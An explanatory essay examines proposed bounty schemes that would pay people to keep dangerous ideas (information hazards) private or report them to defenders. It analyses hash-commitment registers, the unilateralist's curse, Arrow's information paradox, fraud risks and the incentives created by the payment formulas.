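# Paying People to Report Dangerous Ideas and Keep Them Private: Bounty Designs for Information Hazards and How They Fail

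## What is an information hazard, and why pay someone who finds one?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The philosopher Bostrom (2011) coined the term in *Information Hazards* and classified such risks. Since then a handful of people, mostly on internet forums, have asked whether some body could pay a person who comes across a dangerous idea to keep it private, or to tell only those who need to know. The payment would be a bounty, like the sums that software companies pay people who report security flaws, and a bounty office would register the ideas, judge them and pay. Nobody appears to have run such an office for dangerous ideas.

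Bostrom's definition covers true information that may cause harm. It leaves out false information, such as false propaganda and bad medical advice, which can also hurt people. Because the definition concerns risk, the harm need not happen. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* points out that if a technology looks dangerous, an article describing it can be an information hazard whether or not the danger later proves real. Information can also carry such a risk and still be worth publishing because the benefits are larger. The same essay corrects the common mistake of using the term only for knowledge that hurts the person who has it. Film spoilers are a mild example of that kind, but the hazards a bounty would target mostly threaten other people, who may never hear the idea.

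Bostrom lists more than thirty types of information hazard. Three of them matter for a bounty, and they differ in how much information has to leak before harm becomes possible.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a weapon. One example is the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) notes that one team synthesised and published it, although other researchers might have refrained for biosecurity reasons.

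An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous even without details. The thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and just demonstrating that something works can have the same effect.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already public. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

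Someone who holds a data hazard can discuss the general subject while withholding the dangerous data, such as a genetic sequence. An idea hazard is much harder to discuss safely, because a one-sentence hint may reveal the whole idea. Attention hazards limit the bounty itself, because an adversary who learns that somebody is paying large sums for secrecy in some field also learns which field to search.

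Most information hazards don't call for a bounty. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response is none, because the benefits of information so far outweigh its costs. Aird (2020), in *Information hazards*, suggested a quick screen for the cases that deserve thought, based on the "potency" of the information and its "counterfactual rarity", roughly how few people would have it anyway. The bounty designs treat potency as danger, which is the office's estimate of the harm the idea would do if it spread. They replace counterfactual rarity with its opposite, rediscovery probability, which is the chance that someone else would have found the idea without this finder.

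### Why finders publish

A researcher who has a new idea and suspects it is dangerous still has reasons to publish it. Publishing establishes priority, earns citations and improves the researcher's chances of getting a better job. Open-science norms, which treat sharing methods and data as part of doing research properly, also encourage publication. A researcher who keeps the idea private gets no reward, and ten years later can't even show that they had the idea, let alone that withholding it did any good.

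Bostrom describes an "unquestioning commitment to the pursuit of truth" as the official policy of most universities, though not always their practice. He also expects scholars to be biased towards thinking that their own field deserves promotion. Even people who study risks professionally will be tempted to share a good idea, as anyone would.

Employers and governments already pay some people to keep quiet, by employing them under non-disclosure agreements and secrecy laws. But an idea that someone has on their own may fall outside every contract and law, leaving only conscience to stop them from sharing it. The computer scientist Hillis (2006), in *The idea that we should all share our most dangerous ideas*, wrote that he does not share his own most dangerous ideas. Presumably many others do the same without writing about it.

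There are "few incentives not to publish dangerous information", as the forum user niplav wrote in *niplav's shortform*, and people probably share more information hazards than they should. The lack of incentives is hard to dispute, but the claim about oversharing is a guess, because nobody has counted the dangerous ideas that people kept to themselves, and it's hard to see how anybody could. There is, however, an argument that conscience will fail in a predictable direction even if everyone has one.

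### The unilateralist's curse

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission releases more neutrons than it takes to trigger it, and realised that this could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. For reasons of conscience, he vowed to tell no one. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and some of them may well have made the same vow. After war broke out, he began to worry about a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

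*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives publishing a dangerous idea as a possible example of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people could each publish the idea. All of them want the best for everyone, and each honestly estimates whether publishing would do more good than harm. Because their estimates differ, if each person acts on their own, the idea comes out as soon as one person thinks it should, and that is whoever most underestimates the danger. This can happen without anyone being greedy or careless. Auctions have the same structure. The bidder with the highest estimate wins, and so may have paid too much "in the estimation of all the other participants", as Armstrong (2016) puts it in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

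Suppose publishing an idea would do one unit of net harm, and each holder's estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single holder then has a 15.9% chance, q, of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. If N people hold the idea and judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The last column of the table adds a bounty that persuades exactly one holder to stay silent.

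| People who hold the idea | Chance that someone publishes | Chance if one holder takes a payment and stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 40.4% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 96.2% |

With four holders, the chance that at least one discloses the idea is already about even, as Bostrom and colleagues also find. The last column shows that buying the silence of one holder out of two nearly halves the risk, while buying the silence of one out of twenty barely reduces it. When many people have the idea, a bounty has to change the behaviour of almost all of them to make much difference. A private deal with one person can't do that, but a standing public offer might.

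A standing offer could also work by making each holder more cautious. Assuming that initiatives in general are as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that two holders should each go ahead only if the benefit looks larger than 0.54 units, and four holders only if it looks larger than 1. In the example above, four holders who all use a threshold of 1 publish by mistake 8.8% of the time instead of 49.9%. A reward that holders lose by publishing might push them towards such a threshold, if money affects this kind of decision at all.

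Ordinarily, the holders could talk it over, but discussing an information hazard is itself a disclosure, and they may not know who the other holders are.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues, however, that the curse affects only people who act naively on their own impression. A rational holder would reason that publishing makes a difference only if nobody else publishes, that in this case everyone else must think it a bad idea, and that they are probably right. The holder would therefore keep quiet without a bounty or any communication with the others. This logic seems correct, and Bostrom and colleagues make much the same point, but it describes people's actual behavior poorly. Lewis and colleagues ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges, and found that people typically act unilaterally too often. They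 also found that people dislike sole responsibility for a bad outcome, and that this reluctance reduces the excess when only a few can act and they know the stakes are high.

Taken with the table, that result implies that a bounty is most effective where it is less needed. When few people hold an idea, paying one of them makes everyone much safer, but fear of blame already partly restrains them. Restraint is weakest when many people hold the idea, and paying one of them then adds almost no safety.

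A more basic objection is that people who break ranks often turn out to be right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues this and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that the historical record does not support their principle. They can point to clear failures, such as Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and hadn't, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But they say only that it is perhaps too soon to judge the case of the *Progressive*, the American magazine whose staff pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb after four governments had kept it secret. The objection seems strong against a general rule of deferring to the cautious, but weaker against paying for a narrow class of ideas, provided that somebody can draw the class narrowly.

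### Paying for silence and paying for reporting

A bounty can have either of two aims, and much of the confusion in the forum discussions comes from running them together.

The first reason to pay a finder is to keep the idea private. If no defence against the idea exists and telling people about it would not produce one, the most anyone can do is delay the harm. The payment should therefore reward the finder for how long the idea stays private, so it has to come late. The office doesn't need to learn the idea during that time. The finder can register a hash commitment, a short code computed from the text, and use it later to prove that the text existed at registration without revealing the text now.

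The second aim is reporting, which matters when someone could prepare a defence if they knew about the hazard. The value then lies in getting the content to that person, and every month of delay is a loss. The payment therefore has to come early, in exchange for the text itself. A scheme that added money for each year of silence would pay the finder to withhold a fixable weakness from the person who could fix it.

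Reporting an idea also differs from publishing it. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish observe that in biology, mentioning some ideas to one key researcher achieves almost all of the benefit of sharing them and avoids most of the risk. In the forum thread *How to disclose a new x-risk* (an x-risk, or existential risk, threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects), the leading answer recommends disclosing in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones, as software engineers do when they tell people who can fix a flaw before people who can exploit it. In the same thread, a member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, offers a private contact form and asks people to leave sensitive details out of it. No payment is involved, which is some reason to doubt that people need a bounty to report an idea as much as they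 need one to keep quiet about it, at least if they already mean well and know whom to ask.

A finder can't always tell whether news of a discovery would do more to help attackers or defenders. Bostrom and colleagues imagine vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. News of it could help someone build a weapon, but it could also help others develop defences. Even when a defence is possible, a report isn't always useful. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, argued that there are so many ways to cause a pandemic that the best protection is broad technology that works against most of them. On that view, reporting one more way adds little, and a funder would again want to buy the finder's silence.

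### Three proposals from internet forums

The idea of paying people purely for silence came up in a question on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The thread dates from the end of August 2019 or later, since a reply links to an essay from that date. An anonymous poster claimed to have an idea about as harmful as a much better way to get children to start using nicotine, said that disclosing it would not lead to a countermeasure, and asked how the world could reward people in that position for keeping quiet. The most popular reply read this as blackmail. The poster answered that silence was the default whether or not anybody paid, and another commenter agreed that the question was about incentives. Any offer to buy silence invites this misreading. The same thread produced the "reverse patent office", which would accept encrypted ideas and pay their finders only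 once the idea had surfaced in the world, with more money for a longer delay.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a bounty for disclosing existential risks that were not yet on a list of known ones. Its author thought that even $100 million might be a fair price for a risk with more than a 5% chance of occurring each year, and saw the headlines such a sum would make as an advantage. A commenter who had spent four years at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute in Cambridge, replied that this was in a way a prize for coming up with new dangerous ideas. Another commenter preferred an unpaid hotline to trusted experts. The author then added a note at the top saying that commenters had judged the bounty a bad idea, but left the post up for the sake of their replies.

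The third proposal, *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)*, would mainly pay finders to stay silent, with an option for those who want their money sooner. It is the only one of the three with a payment formula. Niplav and a co-author developed it in four hours of armchair thinking and two hours of discussion, without a literature review. They called it Bad IDEA because they expected it to do more harm than good in biosecurity. They expected it to do more good than harm in research that makes AI systems more capable, because people there already post their information hazards on public preprint servers.

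## How would such a bounty work, step by step?

Under Bad IDEA, a finder registers an idea without telling the office what it is. In *Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists (Bad I.D.E.A)*, registration takes four steps:

1. The finder writes a description of the idea, preferably a long one.
2. The finder runs the description through a hash function, a standard program that turns any text into a short code.
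3. The finder sends the code to the bounty office and keeps the description.
4. The office stores the code.

Under payment on publication, the finder sends in the description if the idea later becomes public. The office computes the description's hash, checks it against the stored code, estimates how dangerous the idea is and pays according to a formula. It then deletes both the code and the description. A finder who doesn't want to wait can ask for early payment, called an "intermediate payout". The office makes the same checks and pays while the idea is still private, then deletes the description but keeps the code.

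Niplav and the co-author don't explain why the office keeps the code after early payment. Presumably it lets the office recognise the same text if the finder submits it again once the idea is public, either to pay a remaining balance or to refuse to pay twice. But the code only matches that exact text. A finder could commit fraud by registering two differently worded descriptions of one idea, taking early payment on one, and claiming on the other years later. Deleting the first description makes leaks less likely, but the office would then have nothing to compare the second with and would have to rely on an examiner remembering the first.

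### What a hash commitment proves

A hash function is easy to compute, and its output has the same length however long the input is. With a good one, nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same output. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows how to run it backwards, so anyone who wants to recover the text has to guess texts and hash each one until a code matches.

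Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed using such codes to show when somebody had written something down, such as an inventor's first record of a patentable idea. They first described a simpler scheme, a "digital safety-deposit box", where clients send whole documents to a service that dates and stores them. An eavesdropper could read a document on the way, and the service could read it at any time afterwards and might lose or damage its copy. If the client sends only the hash, the service never sees the document, which is the main advantage when the document contains a dangerous idea.

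When the finder produces a text that matches the code, the office learns little except that the text existed by the registration date. The finder may have had the idea ten years before registering it, or may have heard it from a colleague the previous evening. Bad IDEA is meant to reward the time since discovery, but the office can measure only the time since registration. The match is also no evidence that the idea is dangerous. Nor can the office tell from the codes how many people have registered the same idea, because descriptions in different words produce unrelated codes.

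A commitment also doesn't stop people from sharing what they committed to. Ethereum Blog's *On Anti-Pre-Revelation Games* (2015) describes this problem in a voting system where people first submit hashes of their votes and reveal the votes later. Voters who want to collude can show each other their votes early and check them against the hashes. Similarly, a finder who wanted to sell a dangerous idea could show a buyer the text and a receipt from the bounty office to prove that the idea had been in the register for years. The office can't easily stop issuing receipts, because an honest finder needs one in case the office loses the entry or denies receiving it.

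An employee of the office could also cheat by waiting for a dangerous idea to surface, writing it up, and entering the code under a date ten years earlier. Because the payment grows with delay, that false date could be worth a lot of money. Haber and Stornetta's remedy is to link the receipts by including data from each one in the next. To insert an old entry, the office would then have to alter receipts that other people already hold. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used this method since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the company's current hash printed in the *New York Times*. A bounty office could print one code a week that covers its whole register without revealing the contents. That would date each entry to within a week, which is precise enough when payments depend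 on years.

### The reverse patent office

The anonymous poster in *How should I dispose of a dangerous idea* pointed out that farmers are regularly paid not to grow certain crops, and asked how somebody could pay for silence without first demanding to hear the idea. The comparison is a little loose, because an inspector can't check that someone has kept quiet the way they can check that a field is empty. A commenter proposed the reverse patent office in response.

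The finder encrypts the idea, submits it, and keeps the key. The office watches for new ideas in the world. When it notices a harmful one, it uses criteria it set beforehand to decide whether delaying the idea was worthwhile. Finders who had submitted the same idea then send instructions for decrypting their entries. The office pays them only at this point, according to how long ago each entry arrived, with compound interest.

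This office therefore stores the whole idea, although in a form it can't read without the key. A hash doesn't contain the text, so a thief who stole Bad IDEA's register would get much less. But a Bad IDEA finder has to keep the exact description for as long as it takes, and if one comma changes, the hash no longer matches. People may be bad at this. In the LessWrong thread *A sealed prediction*, a commenter noted that nearly eight years had passed without anyone revealing the text behind a published hash, and that they had seen many hashed predictions but never one opened. This is weak evidence that finders would lose their files, because no money depended on those predictions and some of the people who made them were probably just wrong and kept quiet.

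The reverse patent office also has to start the claims process itself. It presumably has to announce which recently published ideas it considers harmful enough to pay for, so that finders know when to send their keys. That would be a public list of dangerous ideas, and so an attention hazard. In Bad IDEA, the finder has to notice that the idea has become public, and the office can then pay privately.

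Some finders may not need to be paid. In *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions*, a LessWrong user observed that many people claim to have ideas for building artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) that they consider too dangerous to publish. The user suggested that they encrypt and register the ideas, then get credit later if they turn out to be right. This would restore the credit for being first that a researcher gives up by not publishing, but it wouldn't help someone who needs citations to get a job next year.

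### Why the office can't price an idea it hasn't read

The main difficulty with early payment is Arrow's information paradox. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow observed of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has obtained it for nothing.

Knuteson (2016) illustrates this problem with a story in *Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange*. One scientist discovers a property of a molecule and wants to sell the discovery for $100,000 to another, who is working on a cure for a rare disease and would pay for anything that helps. The buyer can't judge the discovery until she hears it, and once she has heard it she has no reason to pay. Both know this, so the seller never gets in touch and the cure arrives fifteen years late.

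A bounty office that buys reports is in the buyer's position. It could read about a weakness, pass the information to people who can fix it, then declare the danger low and pay almost nothing. The paradox works differently when the office is buying silence, because the office doesn't want to use the idea. From reading it, the office mainly learns how much damage the finder could do by publishing, which the finder is still free to do. An unscrupulous finder therefore gains bargaining power by disclosing the idea. A conscientious finder would never have published anyway and gains no such power, so this is the person the office can most safely underpay.

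Sellers of ordinary inventions solve the problem with patents, which let them show a buyer the invention and still stop the buyer from using it without paying. But patents normally require publication, which rules them out here. Arrow mentions that a buyer might instead pay what information of that kind has been worth on average in the past. A bounty office could offer a flat sum for every idea in some field without reading any of them, but it would have no past experience to base the sum on, and people with worthless ideas would be the keenest to accept.

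Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that the paradox is less severe than it looks, because a buyer can know beforehand whether a piece of information would be relevant. The buyer is still unsure whether the seller could discover it and will report it reliably. This seems right for many reports. A respected engineer who offers to explain a way around a particular safeguard has told the office a good deal about the report's value without revealing the method. This argument helps less with an idea hazard, because naming the subject may reveal the idea, and relevance to a field doesn't show how dangerous the idea is.

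Knuteson's own solution uses a broker and deposits. In his example, the buyer gives the broker $100 plus a refundable $100 deposit, and the seller gives the broker the answer and $50. The broker keeps $50 whatever happens. If the buyer shows that the answer was correct, the seller gets the $50 back plus another $50. If the buyer shows that it was wrong, the seller loses the $50, the buyer gets the deposit back, and the remaining $100 goes to charity. Neither the buyer nor the broker can make money by calling a correct answer wrong.

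An office could keep its examiners honest as Knuteson's scheme does, by paying them a fixed fee and giving to charity whatever it saves when they rate an idea harmless. The seller's deposit is harder to copy, because Knuteson limits the scheme to questions whose answers the buyer can eventually check. Nobody can fully check how dangerous a private idea is without letting someone try it, so a finder's deposit would depend on an examiner's opinion.

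Payment on publication avoids most of this. The idea is public by the time the office reads the description, so the finder gives little away and the office can look at what happened. A long description might still contain details that the published version lacks, which is a good reason to delete it afterwards. The office also needs to define "public", because an idea in a preprint that few people have read is technically published, and a visible payment for it would lead many more people to read it.

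### The price of waiting

If a bounty is paid only when the idea becomes public, a finder whose idea stays secret earns nothing. Suppose an idea has the same chance of becoming public every year. If that chance is 10%, the finder has a 98.5% chance of being paid within forty years. At 2% a year the chance of payment is 55%, and at 0.5% it is 18%. The finder's silence matters most for the ideas that are least likely to surface without the finder, but finders of those ideas can expect to wait longest for payment.

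A finder can end the wait by leaking the idea. In the thread about the reverse patent office, a commenter imagined someone who registers an idea at 20, learns at 60 that they have a year to live, and publishes it to collect the money. Another replied that even then, the office would have delayed publication by forty years. That is true if the finder would otherwise have published at 20, but the bounty also gives a reason to publish to a finder who would have kept quiet for life. The first commenter suggested refusing to pay anyone who provably publicised their own idea. The office should have that rule, though it would catch only careless people, since an anonymous post is hard to trace.

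Early payment removes the finder's reason to leak the idea. It also gets the content to someone who might build a defence, which payment on publication can't do. But once paid, the finder still has the idea, and the office has only the finder's promise to keep it private. Holding back part of the sum would give the finder something to lose. If the balance were due only on publication, the finder would again have some reason to leak, so the office could instead pay it on fixed dates for as long as the idea stays private.

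Bad IDEA lets the finder choose between the two, which looks like a mistake because a finder's need for cash has nothing to do with whether a defence is possible. It would make more sense for the office to offer early payment only for kinds of idea that somebody could act on, and to leave everything else unread.

### Guessing the text from its code

A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. CodeHawks' *Rock Paper Scissors* (2025) reports this flaw in an online betting game where players commit to a move by hashing it with extra characters they choose. There are only three moves, so if a player chooses predictable characters, such as "123", an opponent can learn the move by trying all three moves with each guess at the characters.

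A short description of a dangerous idea may be easy to find by testing possible texts, even though such ideas vary widely. Suppose an entry is one sentence that combines one of 1,000 methods with one of 10,000 targets and one of 100 purposes, giving a billion possible entries. The table assumes an attacker who can test a billion texts per second, which a single good graphics card can exceed.

| What the attacker has to guess | Possible texts | Time to try them all |
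|---|---|---|
| The sentence, in a known wording | 1 billion | 1 second |
| The sentence, in any of 1,000 wordings | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |
| The sentence, in any of a billion wordings | 10^18 | 32 years |
| One known sentence followed by 22 random letters and digits | about 3 × 10^39 | about 10^23 years |

The long descriptions preferred in Bad IDEA help only to the extent that their wording is unpredictable. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reported a reward for anyone who recovers the texts used to generate some codes in an American cryptographic standard. The texts are rumoured to be English sentences, so whoever offered the reward evidently thinks it is worth paying people to try to guess whole sentences.

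An attacker who tests guesses against the register would learn something from a match, even though they had already written the idea down. A list of a billion combinations is useless until something marks the few worth trying, and a match would do that.

Random characters solve the problem, and the replies in *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions* recommend them. However, the finder has to store the characters along with the description. A finder who loses a one-sentence entry might be able to retype it from memory, but won't remember 22 random characters forty years later.

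### One code for many predictions

A finder can also cheat in the opposite way, by using the register to claim ideas they never had. In November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger published a code in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* and announced that it belonged to a document naming the next president. They had prepared twelve documents with the same code, each naming a different winner, including Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. After the election, they could have shown only the right one. They used MD5, a popular hash function with a known weakness, and each of the eleven matches took less than two days with a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC.

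Kelsey and Kohno (2006), in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*, describe an attack in which the cheat doesn't even have to list the possible outcomes in advance. The cheat does a great deal of computing, publishes a code, waits for the event, and then writes a text that opens with an accurate account of it and continues with filler chosen to produce the code. They estimate that this takes about 2^87 steps for MD5 and 2^172 for SHA-256, which is far beyond any computer.

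So the office should use SHA-256 or a stronger hash function, and accept only plain text, since Stevens and colleagues hid their extra data inside image objects in PDF files. Hash functions also become less secure with age. Researchers found a way to produce two texts with the same MD5 code in 2004, twelve years after MD5 was published, and an entry in the register may have to last much longer than that. Before an old function fails, finders would have to send a new code made with a newer one, and when they claim, a single text must match both codes. A finder who has lost touch with the office, or forgotten about it, would miss the deadline.

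### Registering hundreds of guesses

A cheat can do something similar without breaking any cryptography. Suppose a speculator registers 500 guesses about dangerous ideas, each with a 0.5% chance of coming true, and the office pays $50,000 for a match. The speculator has a 92% chance of at least one payment and would receive $125,000 on average, without having discovered anything. The office sees only the winning entries, and each looks like the work of a researcher who foresaw a danger and kept it private.

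A registration fee could deter the speculator, but it would have to rise with the reward. In this example, the speculator breaks even at a fee of $250 per entry, and an honest finder whose idea has a 30% chance of surfacing would still expect $15,000 in return. If the office pays $5 million for a match, the fee needed to deter the same speculator is $25,000, which a graduate student can't pay. The fee is also hardest on finders whose ideas never surface, because they get nothing back.

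The app described in *Sealed predictions* uses another remedy for public predictions. It stops users from editing or deleting a prediction once they have sealed it, and unseals it on a set date, so everyone can see the misses as well as the hits. A register of dangerous ideas can't do this, because unsealing the entries would publish them. The office could ask to see all of a finder's entries when the finder claims a bounty, but an honest finder with two ideas would then have to reveal one that is still private. Capping entries per person would avoid that, but the office would have to know who its finders are, and some will insist on staying anonymous.

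### Vague entries

Someone who had registered the sentence "atoms will one day power a terrible weapon" in 1910 could have claimed to have kept quiet about the atomic bomb for decades. A vague entry covers hundreds of specific guesses for a single fee, so charging fees doesn't prevent vague entries.

Knuteson's scheme deals with vagueness by having both sides agree beforehand on what counts as an answer. His buyer asks for a fully specified molecule, so that she doesn't have to pay if she is told only that it resembles something in the excrement of certain insects. A bounty office could similarly require each entry to describe the method, what is needed to carry it out, and the harm it would cause. The office would also need a rule for deciding whether an idea that has surfaced matches an entry. It could, for example, ask whether a specialist who had read only the entry on the day it was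 registered would have known what to try.

Any such rule will produce disputes. Arrow saw "enormous difficulties" in separating one item of information from others that sound similar, even for ordinary inventions, where patent lawyers could help. A strict rule would deny payment to finders whose idea surfaces in a slightly different form, while a loose one would reward vague submissions like the sentence about atoms. Requiring detail also makes the descriptions more dangerous to keep at home and pushes finders to develop ideas they might have left alone. For example, what Rotblat realised about uranium fission in 1939 fits in a sentence, and an office that demanded more would have been asking him to start designing the bomb.

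## How should the payment grow with danger and delay?

Once an entry matches an idea that has surfaced, the office has to decide how much to pay. In Bad IDEA, the sum depends on the danger of the idea (d), the delay between registration and payment (t), the number of finders (n) and the rediscovery probability (p). Niplav and the co-author propose this formula for what each finder receives:

f = (d·t)/n + p·√d

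They also give a version with which they hope to punish people who go looking for hazards:

f = (d·t)/n − (1 − p)·√d

They call the equations "pointers", and write of the reward function, "We know it'll be Goodharted, but we can at least try." Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to push it up. The formula came from a few hours of armchair thinking and is not a finished price list, but working through it reveals several problems that a more careful formula would also have to solve.

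The table shows what one finder would receive if the rediscovery probability is 0.2.

| Danger (d) | Delay (t) | d·t/n | p·√d | Payment, first formula | Payment, punishing formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | 100 | 2 | 102 | 92 |
| 100 | 10 years | 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 | 992 |
| 10,000 | 1 year | 10,000 | 20 | 10,020 | 9,920 |
| 10,000 | 10 years | 100,000 | 20 | 100,020 | 99,920 |

Danger and delay decide almost everything. The term with the rediscovery probability adds 2% to the smallest payment and 0.02% to the largest.

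The two formulas always differ by √d, because −(1 − p)·√d equals p·√d − √d. The punishing version is the first formula minus a flat charge, and rediscovery probability has the same weight in both. The charge makes the payment negative only at the beginning, for the first 29 days with a danger of 100 and the first three days with a danger of 10,000. A finder who went looking for hazards could escape the punishment by waiting a month, so the charge probably wouldn't discourage much searching.

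### Units

Niplav and the co-author don't give units for danger, delay or payment, and the results depend heavily on the units chosen. Suppose an idea would do $1 million of harm, its only finder has kept it private for a year, the rediscovery probability is again 0.2, and the office pays in the same unit it uses to measure danger.

| Unit of danger | d | Payment, first formula | Payment, punishing formula |
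|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1,000,000 | $1,000,200 | $999,200 |
| Millions of dollars | 1 | $1.2 million | $200,000 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.001 | $7.3 million | The finder owes $24.3 million |

The square root causes this. Switching from dollars to billions of dollars divides d by a billion but √d by only about 32,000, so the rediscovery term grows from a negligible share of the first formula's payment in the first row to 86% in the last. Measuring the delay in days rather than years would have the opposite effect, because it would multiply d·t by 365 and leave the other term unchanged.

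An office could fix this by putting a constant in front of each term, but most of the effort would go into choosing them. The constant in front of d·t sets how much the office pays for each year of silence per unit of danger. If it is 1 and danger is measured in dollars of harm, the office pays the full cost of the harm for one year's delay and ten times that for ten years. For any delay longer than a year, it would be cheaper to let the harm happen and compensate the victims, where compensation is possible.

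The value of a year's delay depends on the type of harm. If an idea would get more children to start using nicotine, as in the example from *How should I dispose of a dangerous idea*, each year it stays private prevents roughly one year's worth of new users, so a payment that grows by the same amount each year seems about right. Delaying a single catastrophe only moves it to a later date. If a funder discounts future harm at 3% a year, putting off $1 million of harm is worth about $259,000 for ten years and $699,000 for forty, and can never be worth more than $1 million. A payment that grew by $30,000 a year would exceed that limit after 33 years.

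The commenter who proposed the reverse patent office assumed that any delay is good, because a harmful idea does more damage the earlier it emerges. That is plausible when defences improve by themselves. But equipment also gets cheaper, so an idea that only a national laboratory could carry out today might be within reach of a small group in twenty years. Publishing it now would at least give defenders those twenty years to prepare.

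The payment could also rise more slowly than the danger. To keep a researcher quiet, the office only has to outbid the rewards of publishing, such as citations and a better job, and those don't grow a hundredfold when the danger does. Greater danger still justifies a higher payment, because it is then worth winning over people who want more money, including anyone with a rich buyer. But if the whole payment grew with √d, an examiner who overestimated the danger tenfold would overpay by a factor of about three instead of ten, and finders would gain less by exaggerating.

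### When a finder would cash in

Apart from the small rediscovery term, the payment in Bad IDEA grows in proportion to the delay. Waiting from year one to year two doubles it, but waiting from year twenty to year twenty-one adds only 5%. A finder who prefers money sooner will stop waiting when the yearly percentage increase is too small to make up for the wait.

If the finder discounts future money at a rate r, a payment after t years is worth d·t·e^(−rt) to them at registration, which is highest when t = 1/r. A finder who discounts at 5% a year should therefore collect the payment after twenty years, and one who discounts at 20% after five. The rediscovery term barely changes the best date, moving it forward by a week when the danger is 100 and the rediscovery probability is 0.2.

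In this calculation, a finder would wait just as long with a recipe for a global catastrophe as with a minor nuisance, because a higher danger d multiplies the payment by the same factor at every date. Paying more for dangerous ideas may persuade more people to register them, but under this formula it doesn't persuade anyone to keep them private for longer.

Real people may be quite impatient. *Individual Discount Rates*, by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, combines laboratory and field experiments and estimates a mean discount rate of 0.33 a year, after correcting for journals' reluctance to publish unintuitive results. At that rate, the best time to collect the payment is after about three years. The table shows what a payment that grows by $10,000 a year would be worth to different finders at registration.

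| Cash in after | Payment | Worth at 5% | Worth at 20% | Worth at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $30,000 | $25,800 | $16,500 | $11,100 |
| 5 years | $50,000 | $38,900 | $18,400 | $9,600 |
| 20 years | $200,000 | $73,600 | $3,700 | $270 |
| 40 years | $400,000 | $54,100 | $134 | $0.74 |

The last column probably exaggerates. Experimenters can't easily make people wait forty years, and someone who is impatient about the next few months may be less impatient about the 2060s. Estimates also vary widely between studies. *Individual Discount Rates* reports that people are more patient when experimenters frame the choice negatively, so an office might do better to tell finders they have an account that they would lose by publishing. Nobody has tried this with dangerous ideas. Still, the experiments give little reason to expect most people to wait for decades.

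If the office pays early, a finder collects the money on the best date, and the office then has nothing left to offer for further silence. Paying on publication is worse, because the formula then gives each finder their own best date to leak the idea.

Other risks bring that date forward. If there is a 3% chance each year that the finder dies or the office runs out of money, a finder who discounts at 5% should use 8% instead and collect the payment after twelve and a half years rather than twenty.

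### Compound interest

The reverse patent office would pay compound interest, so the payment would grow by a fixed percentage each year. If that percentage is higher than the finder's discount rate, the finder always gains by waiting another year. The commenter who proposed this expected it to remove the incentive to "harvest" an idea by registering it and then disclosing it.

Compound interest would keep patient finders quiet, but a finder whose discount rate is higher than the interest rate does best by cashing in immediately. At 8% interest, someone who discounts at 5% would wait forever, while someone who discounts at 20% would want to publish the idea the day after registering it. The straight-line formula would have kept the second person quiet for five years. Compound interest therefore makes patient people more reliable and impatient people less so, and the office can't tell from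 a hash how patient a finder is.

The office could raise the interest rate until almost everyone is willing to wait, but its debts would soon become absurdly large. The table shows how a $10,000 bounty would grow.

| Interest rate | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16,300 | $26,500 | $70,400 |
| 8% | $21,600 | $46,600 | $217,000 |
| 35% | $201,000 | $4 million | $1.6 billion |

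A rate of 35% would be just enough to keep the average participant in the experiments willing to wait. Even 8% is expensive, because an office that promises 8% and earns 5% on its savings has to set aside about $31,000 at registration to pay $217,000 forty years later.

The office also can't know how much to save. An examiner judges the danger only when the finder files a claim, so until then the office doesn't know whether an entry will cost $500 or $5 million, or whether the idea will ever surface.

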